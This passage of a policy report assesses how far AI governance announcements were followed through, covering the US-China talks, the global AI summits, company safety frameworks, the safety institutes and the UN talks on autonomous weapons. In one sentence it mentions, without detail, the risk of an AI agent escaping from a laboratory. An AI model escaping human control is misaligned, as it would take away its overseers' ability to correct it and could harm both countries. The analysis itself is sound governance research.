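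Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government committed to the AI talks would tighten chip controls around a summit in 70 per cent of cases, and an uncommitted one in 80 per cent. An observer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the government was committed should lower that estimate only to 18 per cent after new controls. If a committed government would let a promised meeting lapse in 15 per cent of cases and an uncommitted one in 50 per cent, a lapse alone should lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 7 per cent. A lapsed meeting is better evidence of a government's commitment than new chip controls are, although it gets less press attention.

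A rival's actions count against a thaw if they break the wording of a promise, remove the means of keeping it, or are cited by a government as a reason to stop talking. The November chip curbs meet none of these conditions for the AI Dialogue. Greer had said that chip controls were not part of the September talks, according to Huxiu, and the leaders met as planned three days after the curbs. China also went ahead with the September talks after three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. That is a better record than in 2022, when China cancelled military talks over a visit to Taiwan.

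The curbs are more relevant to the trade truce. Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, described the October 2025 Busan pledge as a promise that neither side would take steps the other saw as major escalations. His main examples were American chip controls and Chinese rare earth controls. The leaders extended the truce by two months in September. If Beijing regards the new curbs as a major escalation, Washington has damaged that promise, and the AI talks could suffer because the same officials handle the truce.

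China has also bought few of the chips that Washington allows. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, and by May Beijing was holding up the deal. Lee explained that Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared dependence on American technology. She suggested judging by actual shipments which group was winning. In November Bessent reported "a paucity of orders", which suggests that the security officials were ahead. China's reluctance reflects industrial policy more than a judgment about AI safety, but Washington can't easily use chip sales to reward cooperation if Beijing may not want the chips.

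On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would cover restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but not access through a website or API. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft looks like ordinary rivalry and gives Beijing something to bargain with. It would also give officials the legal power over exports that they would need to keep a future promise about dangerous models.

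Trump's speeches are harder to reconcile with his treasury secretary's plans. In September he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control.

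The speech was consistent with the September text, which commits Washington only to exchange views and set up a channel, but it suggests a limit to how far the talks can go. Abiri argues that they should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system, and Trump would probably reject an agreement that imposed such duties. Opposition to regulation could also weaken the channel, because a government can pass on only the accidents it hears about. If American companies had no duty to report a serious incident quickly, Beijing might learn of it from the news before hearing from Washington.

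### Who runs the talks

In 2024 diplomats and security officials ran the dialogue. In 2026 economic officials took over, with Bessent leading for the United States and He Lifeng for China in the New York talks. One advantage of the change is that AI is less likely to drop off the agenda through neglect, because the two men have to meet on trade anyway. The September talks were the eighth round of trade consultations, whereas the officials who met in Geneva in 2024 had no other reason to see each other.

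China's commerce ministry promised to continue the follow-up work within the trade consultations, Global Times reported. If a new tariff war ended those consultations, the AI talks could stop too, even if neither side had any complaint about AI.

Bessent also does not control much of what he has promised. The Commerce Department sets the chip controls, and after a dispute over Nvidia he had to play down his differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He has no authority over the armed forces either, although he announced the agreement on military decisions. He has access to the president and has taken a personal interest in the channel since he proposed it. But an agreement that depends on one official may not survive his departure.

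At least two Chinese ministries have a claim to the channel, but Huxiu found in September that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for it. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said on 28 September that China was willing to continue the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI with the United States, using the name of the 2024 talks. The ministry placed the talks within a larger system of governance centred on the United Nations. In October Wang Yi told two American visitors that the countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The foreign ministry seems to want something broader than Bessent's alert line.

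Neither government has named an official who can phone its country's AI companies at night and get an answer, though that would be the most useful appointment either could make for the channel.

### Whether fear of cyberattacks will last

Both governments have become afraid of what AI can do to their computer networks, which is the best reason to expect more from these talks than from those in 2024. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities, a limited release. According to Lee, Chinese officials first dismissed it as American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access. They later worried that American companies would develop such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecommunications and logistics exposed. She thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

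Both governments are afraid, but largely of each other. Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. Beijing fears that lead. Each government can reduce its own risk by getting ahead, so their fear gives them a reason to race as well as to talk. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, as a chance to overtake the United States.

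American and Chinese interests coincide most clearly on accidents and criminals. An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory could damage either country, and neither wants to retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. This shared interest should last whichever country leads in AI, and it might grow as the two become more equal, because each would then have more to fear from the other's mistakes. Huxiu cites a Stanford index in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one in only about 55 per cent of user comparisons, although such comparisons measure general quality rather than hacking skill.

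The US and China share an interest in stopping criminals, but China's open models make it hard to agree on how. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. The protocol Bessent described in May would have aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, which China could hardly do while its companies released such models openly. China's draft export controls exempt technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Beijing therefore doesn't seem to be planning the change a serious protocol would require. If it did begin to restrict the most capable open models after an agreement, that would be strong evidence of the agreement's depth, because China would be giving up one of its industry's main advantages.

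Washington could make a comparable sacrifice. Triolo suggests it consider bringing China "under a protective umbrella" for defensive uses, so that Chinese operators could also use advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An American government that only wanted calm would be unlikely to do this, because the same tools could strengthen a rival and hawks at home would object. The fear of cyberattacks makes an incident channel worthwhile for both sides, but so far it has not led either to give up anything valuable.

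### Scores and dated tests

Three announcements are old enough to score at both dates.

| Announcement | Level at 12 months | Level at 24 months | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI, November 2023 | 1 | 1 | Officials met once, in Geneva |
| Second round of the dialogue, August 2024 | 0 | 0 | No session by August 2026 |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | 0 | 0 | No body, procedure or change that outsiders can check |

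A generous scorer could give the Geneva talks a 2 at 24 months, because the White House linked the Lima nuclear statement to them. The lower score seems better, since the leaders produced only one sentence, reported in separate accounts, and no procedure. The two governments announced the incident channel within 24 months of the Lima statement, but it does not raise that statement's score because neither government has described it as a continuation.

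It is too early to tell whether the announcements of May, September and November 2026 are false thaws, but observers can set the tests for them now, before the results are known.

| Date | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026, G20 summit in Miami | Both governments report that the AI Dialogue has met, or give the same date for it |
| 26 March 2027 | Each government has named an office to run the channel, and both confirm a test message |
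| 14 May 2027 | A published text of the protocol on powerful models, or a statement of what replaced it |
| 26 September 2027 | A written threshold for alerts and a procedure for answering them, which would be level 2 |
| 20 November 2027 | A Chinese official text that confirms the agreement on military decisions |
| 26 September 2028 | A warning after a real incident, confirmed by both sides, which would be level 3 |
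| After 20 January 2029 | The channel still carries warnings under the next American president, which would be level 4 |

The tests in the first half of 2027 are the most useful, because they are early enough to influence decisions and a willing government could pass them easily. Naming an office takes a day, so if neither side has done it by March, technical difficulty will be a poor explanation.

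The Miami summit will be a less clear test. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 there and must also settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, so the public accounts could omit AI simply for lack of room. Another sentence about human control would add almost nothing to those of Lima and Shenzhen. A named Chinese counterpart for the channel would be a much better sign, even if the accounts listed it below minor items.

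## AI summits, declarations and company pledges since 2023

The United States and China have published almost no joint text about AI, but larger groups of governments often do. Since 2023 they have held four AI summits, collected safety promises from 20 companies, opened a treaty for signature and set up two United Nations bodies. Several of these efforts have lasted longer than the bilateral talks, often in a form their founders did not plan.

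### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to write risk-based policies, support an international network of AI safety research, and meet again in 2024. The declaration imposed only light duties. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in total, and its only promise with a date was the next meeting.

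The governments did meet again. By November 2024 several of them also had institutes for testing AI, and an international group of experts had published an interim report on the risks.

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration and a statement of intent on cooperation between their safety institutes. According to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, 27 countries and the EU joined a broader agreement. China took part in the summit but did not sign the broader agreement. The ministers who signed it promised to work on shared risk thresholds, meaning levels of danger that no model should exceed without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals by the next summit. This was the most demanding promise governments made at any of the four summits, but the Paris statement nine months later contained no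 thresholds.

France and India chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the organisers replaced "safety" in its title with "action". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which dealt largely with access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. France used the summit to advertise €109 billion of private investment. A year later the clearest result was Current AI, a partnership that funds public-interest AI projects and started with $400 million.

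India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes it as a decisive turn from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. The totals probably differ because some governments signed late.

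The United States, China and Britain all signed the declaration this time. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists its seven pillars, which include secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI resources. Daily Sabah found voluntary projects in it but no concrete commitments. Fortune (2026) credited the summit with a $200 billion boost but thought it produced few binding promises. The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that Washington would "totally reject" global governance of AI. His government could still sign without contradicting him because the declaration sets no binding rules.

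### Did more signatures mean weaker duties?

| Summit | Signatories of the widest text | Most definite promise by governments | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To meet in 2024 and support a safety research network | Kept |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | To work on shared risk thresholds before Paris | No thresholds appeared |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | To launch a platform for public-interest AI | It opened as Current AI |
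| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 to 91, counting organisations | To take part in voluntary projects | Too early to tell |

The number of signatories tripled while promises about dangerous models weakened. This fits the finding in Hoffman's treaty review that larger negotiating forums tend to produce smaller effects, but four summits are too few to show that adding signatories caused the weaker text. The subject changed most between Seoul and Paris, when the number of signatories roughly doubled and the host and the American government also changed. Any of these could explain the new subject.

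The cause may also run the other way. Most of the countries that joined after 2024 have no company that trains frontier models, the most capable ones, so they have little to promise about testing. They want computing power, skills training and AI tools in their own languages, so a summit about access gives them a reason to sign.

An extra signature is weak evidence of how a country will treat dangerous AI. More than 100 countries sent representatives to New Delhi, and most of them signed. Signalling theory predicts this kind of pooling, in which countries with different intentions all sign, when signing demands nothing of them. Refusals were not much better evidence. Britain rejected the Paris text while running what was probably the best-funded AI testing institute of any government, so its refusal did not mean it had lost interest in safety.

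### Sixteen companies and a deadline

The promises companies made in Seoul are much easier to check, because they involve a document and a date. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later.

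Each company agreed to publish a framework that named the risks it would consider "intolerable", according to the law firm Freshfields. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies had to publish these details before the summit in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, adds that they promised to secure their models' weights and to carry out red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

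Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed them, but said in remarks published by Tech Monitor that governments would obviously have to add regulation.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, found that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework at the time of its count. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 companies. Several of the frameworks appeared in the last week before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, and xAI released only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

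The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, reached a harsher verdict nine days after the deadline. It found that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, although Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline. The two counts differ because METR checked whether a framework existed, while The Midas Project also checked whether it contained everything the company had promised.

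Neither count measures how much the Seoul pledge changed, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks before the summit, Google only four days before. Seven of the other thirteen original companies (54 per cent) published one afterwards. Some of them might have published anyway, since the leading companies had made it normal. Still, seven new documents in nine months is more than most government declarations on AI have produced.

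### How the frameworks have changed

The second half of the promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous, is much harder to check. Each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. A company could make its pledge easy to keep by setting the threshold very high, just as governments can easily comply with treaties that require little of them.

The frameworks have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same that July. Both companies were following their frameworks, and outsiders could test some of the safeguards. No company is known to have abandoned a model because it couldn't reduce the risk. The closest case is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in 2026, though risk may not have been the only reason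 for the limits.

No company seems to have withdrawn its framework completely, but two of the leading ones have loosened the promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and promised to hold back models until it had adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to do this even if its competitors did not, arguing that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

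Other companies have a mixed record. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version of its safety framework and published one in August. Google added new risks to its framework in September 2025, including models that manipulate people, but that spring it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes have the same cause. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, and nobody punishes rivals that carry on. Even a company that made its promise sincerely may find it too hard to keep once competitors catch up. This weakness was visible in May 2024, because the Seoul text included no penalty and no outside judge of compliance.

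The promise to publish is more durable because governments have since made it law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models, and its code of practice calls for a written framework. But the Californian law still lets companies choose most of what their frameworks contain, including the thresholds it can hold them to.

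### Institutes that changed their names

Sunak announced the world's first AI safety institute a week before the Bletchley summit. It grew out of a task force that already had £100 million. Its purpose, according to a statement to the UK Parliament, was to build "public sector capability to conduct safety testing". The American government announced its own institute on the summit's first day. Both governments had decided this beforehand, so the Bletchley Declaration deserves little credit for either institute. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year.

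In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, as the Seoul statement of intent had envisaged. China was not a member. The network's members have since run several joint tests of AI models, comparing how the same model behaves in different languages and when different teams test it.

In 2025, the British and American AI safety institutes and the international network of such institutes all dropped "safety" from their names. In February, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In June, Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work with industry, resist burdensome foreign regulation and examine foreign models. That autumn, the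 center published a critical assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The British and American bodies kept testing whether companies' models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although their new names could give the impression that governments had given up on safety testing. But Britain stopped work on some social harms, and the American body now also serves commercial and strategic aims, which makes it a less natural partner for other countries.

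### Why a payroll lasts longer than a declaration

An institute keeps working until somebody decides to close it, but a declaration has no effect unless somebody decides to act on it. Suppose that a minister has a one in five chance each year of caring enough about AI safety to make any decision on it. A declaration that needs a fresh decision every year would still be in use after three years in less than 1 per cent of cases, while an institute that stays open by default would survive in at least 51 per cent.

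Staff also remain useful after a change of government. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. The new governments had different priorities, but they still wanted people who could tell whether a model was dangerous. Companies also had reason to keep cooperating, because government testers can use classified information about weapons that the companies don't have.

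The same flexibility means an institute can outlast its original purpose. Congress had not created the American institute, so Lutnick could change its mission without a vote. Anyone who relies on such a body should periodically check what its staff are working on.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, also came out of Bletchley and has kept its original purpose better. The British institute provides its secretariat, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. The experts published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The United States did not back the 2026 edition, but it could still be published because people were paid to produce it and governments could comment on the text but not veto it. If every country had needed to approve it, as with a summit declaration, the American refusal might have stopped it.

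### A treaty, a reporting form and two UN bodies

Of these agreements, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has the strongest legal form. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. In its first year, more than a dozen parties signed it and none ratified it.

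The convention's depth is also limited. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each party choose how to address risks from other companies. Governments can also exempt their national security work. The convention therefore fits Koremenos's warning that a binding agreement may impose modest duties. The Council adopted a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights in November 2024, which is enough for level 2. Level 3 would require a party to change its law or practice. Switzerland, which decided in 2025 to ratify and planned to have draft legislation ready by the end of 2026, could be one of the first to do so.

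The G7's Hiroshima process has no legal force, but outsiders can easily see who takes part. In October 2023 the members agreed on a code of conduct that lists eleven actions for AI developers, such as testing models and reporting their limits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tested a reporting form in 2024 and opened it to all companies in February 2025.

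About 20 organisations filed in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many Japanese companies. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not file. Who filed and who didn't is a better measure of the G7's influence than its members' high compliance scores. But nobody verifies the answers, and a company can complete the form by describing what it already does. The process scores 2 at both dates.

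In March 2024, China backed an American resolution at the United Nations on safe and trustworthy AI, and a few months later the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Mishra (2024) notes in *From Competition to Cooperation* that neither resolution covers military AI and that both could end up in "cold storage". In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on governing it.

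Both bodies took shape fairly quickly by UN standards. The General Assembly settled their terms in August 2025 and approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. One of the two votes against came from the United States, which had supported a resolution on AI two years earlier under a different president. The first Dialogue was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Compact scores 2 at 12 months for the agreed terms and stays at 2 at 24 months, because neither body has yet changed what any government does.

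More countries support the panel than support Bengio's report, but the panel may find it harder to say unwelcome things because its authority comes from a vote of governments. If the two reach different conclusions about a risk, governments can choose the one they prefer.

### China's organisation and the APEC text

China first proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, in July 2025. Xi repeated the proposal that November at the summit of APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific economies (Hairsine, 2025, *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change*; Taiwan News). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

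The proposal has no follow-through score because it comes from one government and is not an agreement between rivals. The questions that distinguished the institutes from the declarations also apply to the organisation: who pays the staff, whether they can publish without asking members, and whether any leading AI power besides China belongs. If the organisation only shared models and training with poorer countries, it could still help them, but it would not be evidence of a thaw with Washington.

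At their 2025 summit, APEC leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. Its opening, which describes the leaders' view of AI, is about productivity, prosperity and resilience, and Taiwan News noted that the summit's texts did not mention regulation. In July 2026, a forum in Chengdu issued a follow-up statement with four priority areas, starting with secure development (APEC, 2026).

China then proposed a text for the leaders to adopt in Shenzhen that November. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reported that it would promote AI in health care, education and energy and call for "safe and trusted" development. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported that Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the preparations, announced on 17 November that members had reached an important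 consensus on AI, with a focus on safe deployment and responsible use. Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, pointed out that Chen did not say what members had agreed.

The technology statement APEC (2026) published after the summit is about jobs. It refers to "digital and emerging technologies" throughout and names AI only once, in the title of the 2025 initiative. The word "safety" also appears once, in "occupational safety and health". The statement covers so many of the same subjects as China's proposal that it is probably what became of that proposal. Trump opposed global AI rules at the same meeting (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). APEC decides by consensus, so one member's objection would have been enough to remove the language on safe AI.

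Anyone who recorded Chen's announcement as an agreement on safe AI would have been wrong within three days. *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit* (Zhu, 2026) called the summit "more pomp and circumstance than substance", which is a fair judgment of its results on AI safety.

Unlike most AI declarations, the jobs statement has a standing APEC working group responsible for carrying it out and a requirement that senior officials report on progress every year. Observers will therefore be able to check in 2027 what the working group did. Governments accepted reporting duties for retraining workers but not for dangerous models, presumably because nobody expected reports on retraining to be embarrassing.

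### The scores

| Announcement | Level at 12 months | Level at 24 months | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 2 | 3 | New institutes and an expert report, then joint tests |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | 2 | 2 | A reporting form that about 20 organisations used |
| Seoul government texts, May 2024 | 3 | 3 | The institutes' network ran joint tests |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 3 | 3 | Seven more companies published frameworks |
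| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | 2 | At least 2 | A method for assessing risks, but no ratification in the first year |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 2 | 2 | A UN panel and Dialogue |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 2 | Due February 2027 | Current AI |
| APEC AI initiative, November 2025 | 2 | Due November 2027 | The Chengdu statement |

The New Delhi declaration and the 2026 APEC statement are less than a year old and have no score.

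These scores are higher than the 0 or 1 given to the US-China talks, partly because most members of these groups are not rivals and partly because the scale favours organisations that publish regularly. APEC and the UN publish texts every year whether or not anything else happens, so they will nearly always reach level 2. The groups differ at level 3, and the announcements that reached it were backed by companies or institutes with staff to do the work.

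It is doubtful that the Seoul government texts deserve a 4. The network of AI safety institutes survived the change of president in Washington, but the American institute now has a different mission. The company commitments do not get a 4 either, because competition was their real test and the promise to stop held up badly under it.

### The case for soft declarations

The case for non-binding texts is reasonable. Mishra expects the United States and China to prefer soft law because it lets governments with different values and time horizons compromise. A weak text can also lead to a stronger one, as the Helsinki Final Act led to the inspections agreed in Stockholm eleven years later.

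The Chinese commentator 听风译码 (2026) goes further in *APEC不签条约*, arguing that APEC has lasted 37 years because its decisions do not bind anyone. The commentator compares it to a group chat for the owners in a block of flats, where nobody can issue a fine, but if one owner blocks the corridor, everyone knows by the next day. APEC's practical results include cross-border payment systems and a business travel card with more than 460,000 holders.

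These examples are real successes, but in all of them each member gains by joining and has little to gain by cheating. A country that leaves a shared payment system mostly hurts its own shops. By contrast, a company or country that refuses to hold back a powerful AI model may gain at the others' expense. Disapproval from their peers did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from changing their frameworks, and both explained their reasons in public.

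The best evidence in the summits' defence is the spread of safety frameworks. In 2023 publishing one was a single company's experiment. At the Seoul summit a year later, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by 2026 California law required the largest developers to do so. The summit probably helped by making the idea look normal and by giving critics a list of companies that had fallen behind. It was not solely responsible, since the first framework came out before any of the summits and California's legislators could have copied it directly.

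The shared language has held up less well. If declarations built a common vocabulary, later texts should use the earlier terms and make them more precise. This happened between Bletchley and Seoul, when a general worry about catastrophic harm became a plan for risk thresholds. But the thresholds then disappeared from later texts, and three years after Bletchley the APEC leaders signed a statement that barely used the term "AI". Although the United States and China both signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi, they could not agree on a name for the technology in September 2026.

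Soft declarations on AI have therefore led to firmer arrangements in a few cases, and did so quickly. The network of institutes took six months from the Seoul summit, and most of the company frameworks took nine. No institute or secretariat had the job of drafting the thresholds, which were missing at their first deadline and have not appeared in a summit text since. It will be worth checking whether the declaration from the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027, names who has to write the next draft.

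## Declarations on military AI and talks on autonomous weapons

Declarations on military AI are in one way easier to check than those on civilian AI, because armed forces publish budgets and doctrine, and many of their weapons are eventually used in war. Since 2023, governments have held three summits on military AI, joined a US-led declaration, and continued UN talks on weapons that choose their own targets. Over the same period, the largest armed forces bought more autonomous weapons and reorganised to use them.

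### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in partnership with South Korea. The endorsement figures for the first two texts come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
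| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | No | No |

The A Coruña declaration required little. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at the summit, affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraging clear chains of command. They would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". The signatories listed in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) include Ukraine, which was using AI-guided drones against Russia when it signed.

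A government could therefore have signed without changing any of its weapons, so a refusal is better evidence of its attitude to international rules than of its military plans. The American refusal followed a change of president. China's refusal in 2024 is harder to explain. The Seoul text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a principle Xi Jinping affirmed with Joe Biden two months later. China may have objected to another part of the text, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

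RSIS doubts there will be a fourth summit. The subject has partly moved to the UN. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments held their first exchange on military AI there in June 2026.

### The American declaration

The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. It issued a revised version that November with more than 40 other governments, and nearly 60 had joined by the end of 2024. China and Russia never joined. The declaration asks states to review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the revised version left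 this out.

The agreement was shallow for the United States because these measures required almost nothing new of it. The Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, three weeks before the declaration appeared, and the directive already required senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. The agreement may have been deeper for smaller countries that had no policy of their own.

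The signatories met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on testing, accountability and oversight. Little visible activity followed. The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn from the declaration or called another full meeting. The State Department ran the process, so it could lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which states can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. It has 128 parties, which decide by consensus. They added autonomous weapons to their agenda in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in each of the next three years, and in 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

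The group agreed on eleven general principles in 2019. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* reported that the convention's 2021 review conference failed to agree on rules, notably because of Russian and American opposition. By 2025 even the convention's ordinary meetings had become difficult to hold. That year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

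The expert group did better. In November 2023 the parties told it to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, maintained a draft that governments revised over 30 days of formal meetings. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

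The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that day that the United States and Russia had proposed late deletions and that Washington had formally lobbied at least six countries. At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report still includes human judgement and control over the weapons, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria still considered this a solid basis for a treaty and warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues".

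### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026, shortly before the convention's November review conference, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the convention to begin negotiating a treaty (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against, though the United States had supported a milder resolution on the subject in 2023.

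*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a deadline of 2028. Both plans would have committed the parties to negotiate a protocol, which binds the states that join it.

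In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the proposal was a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. Løvold favours a treaty, but Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also describes hours of argument over a few words.

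Under the final mandate of 21 November, the experts are to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward in a statement included in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text in 2028.

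The consensus rule alone makes a strong text unlikely. If each of the 128 parties had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28 per cent of the time. Governments influence one another, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows why negotiators keep removing words from drafts.

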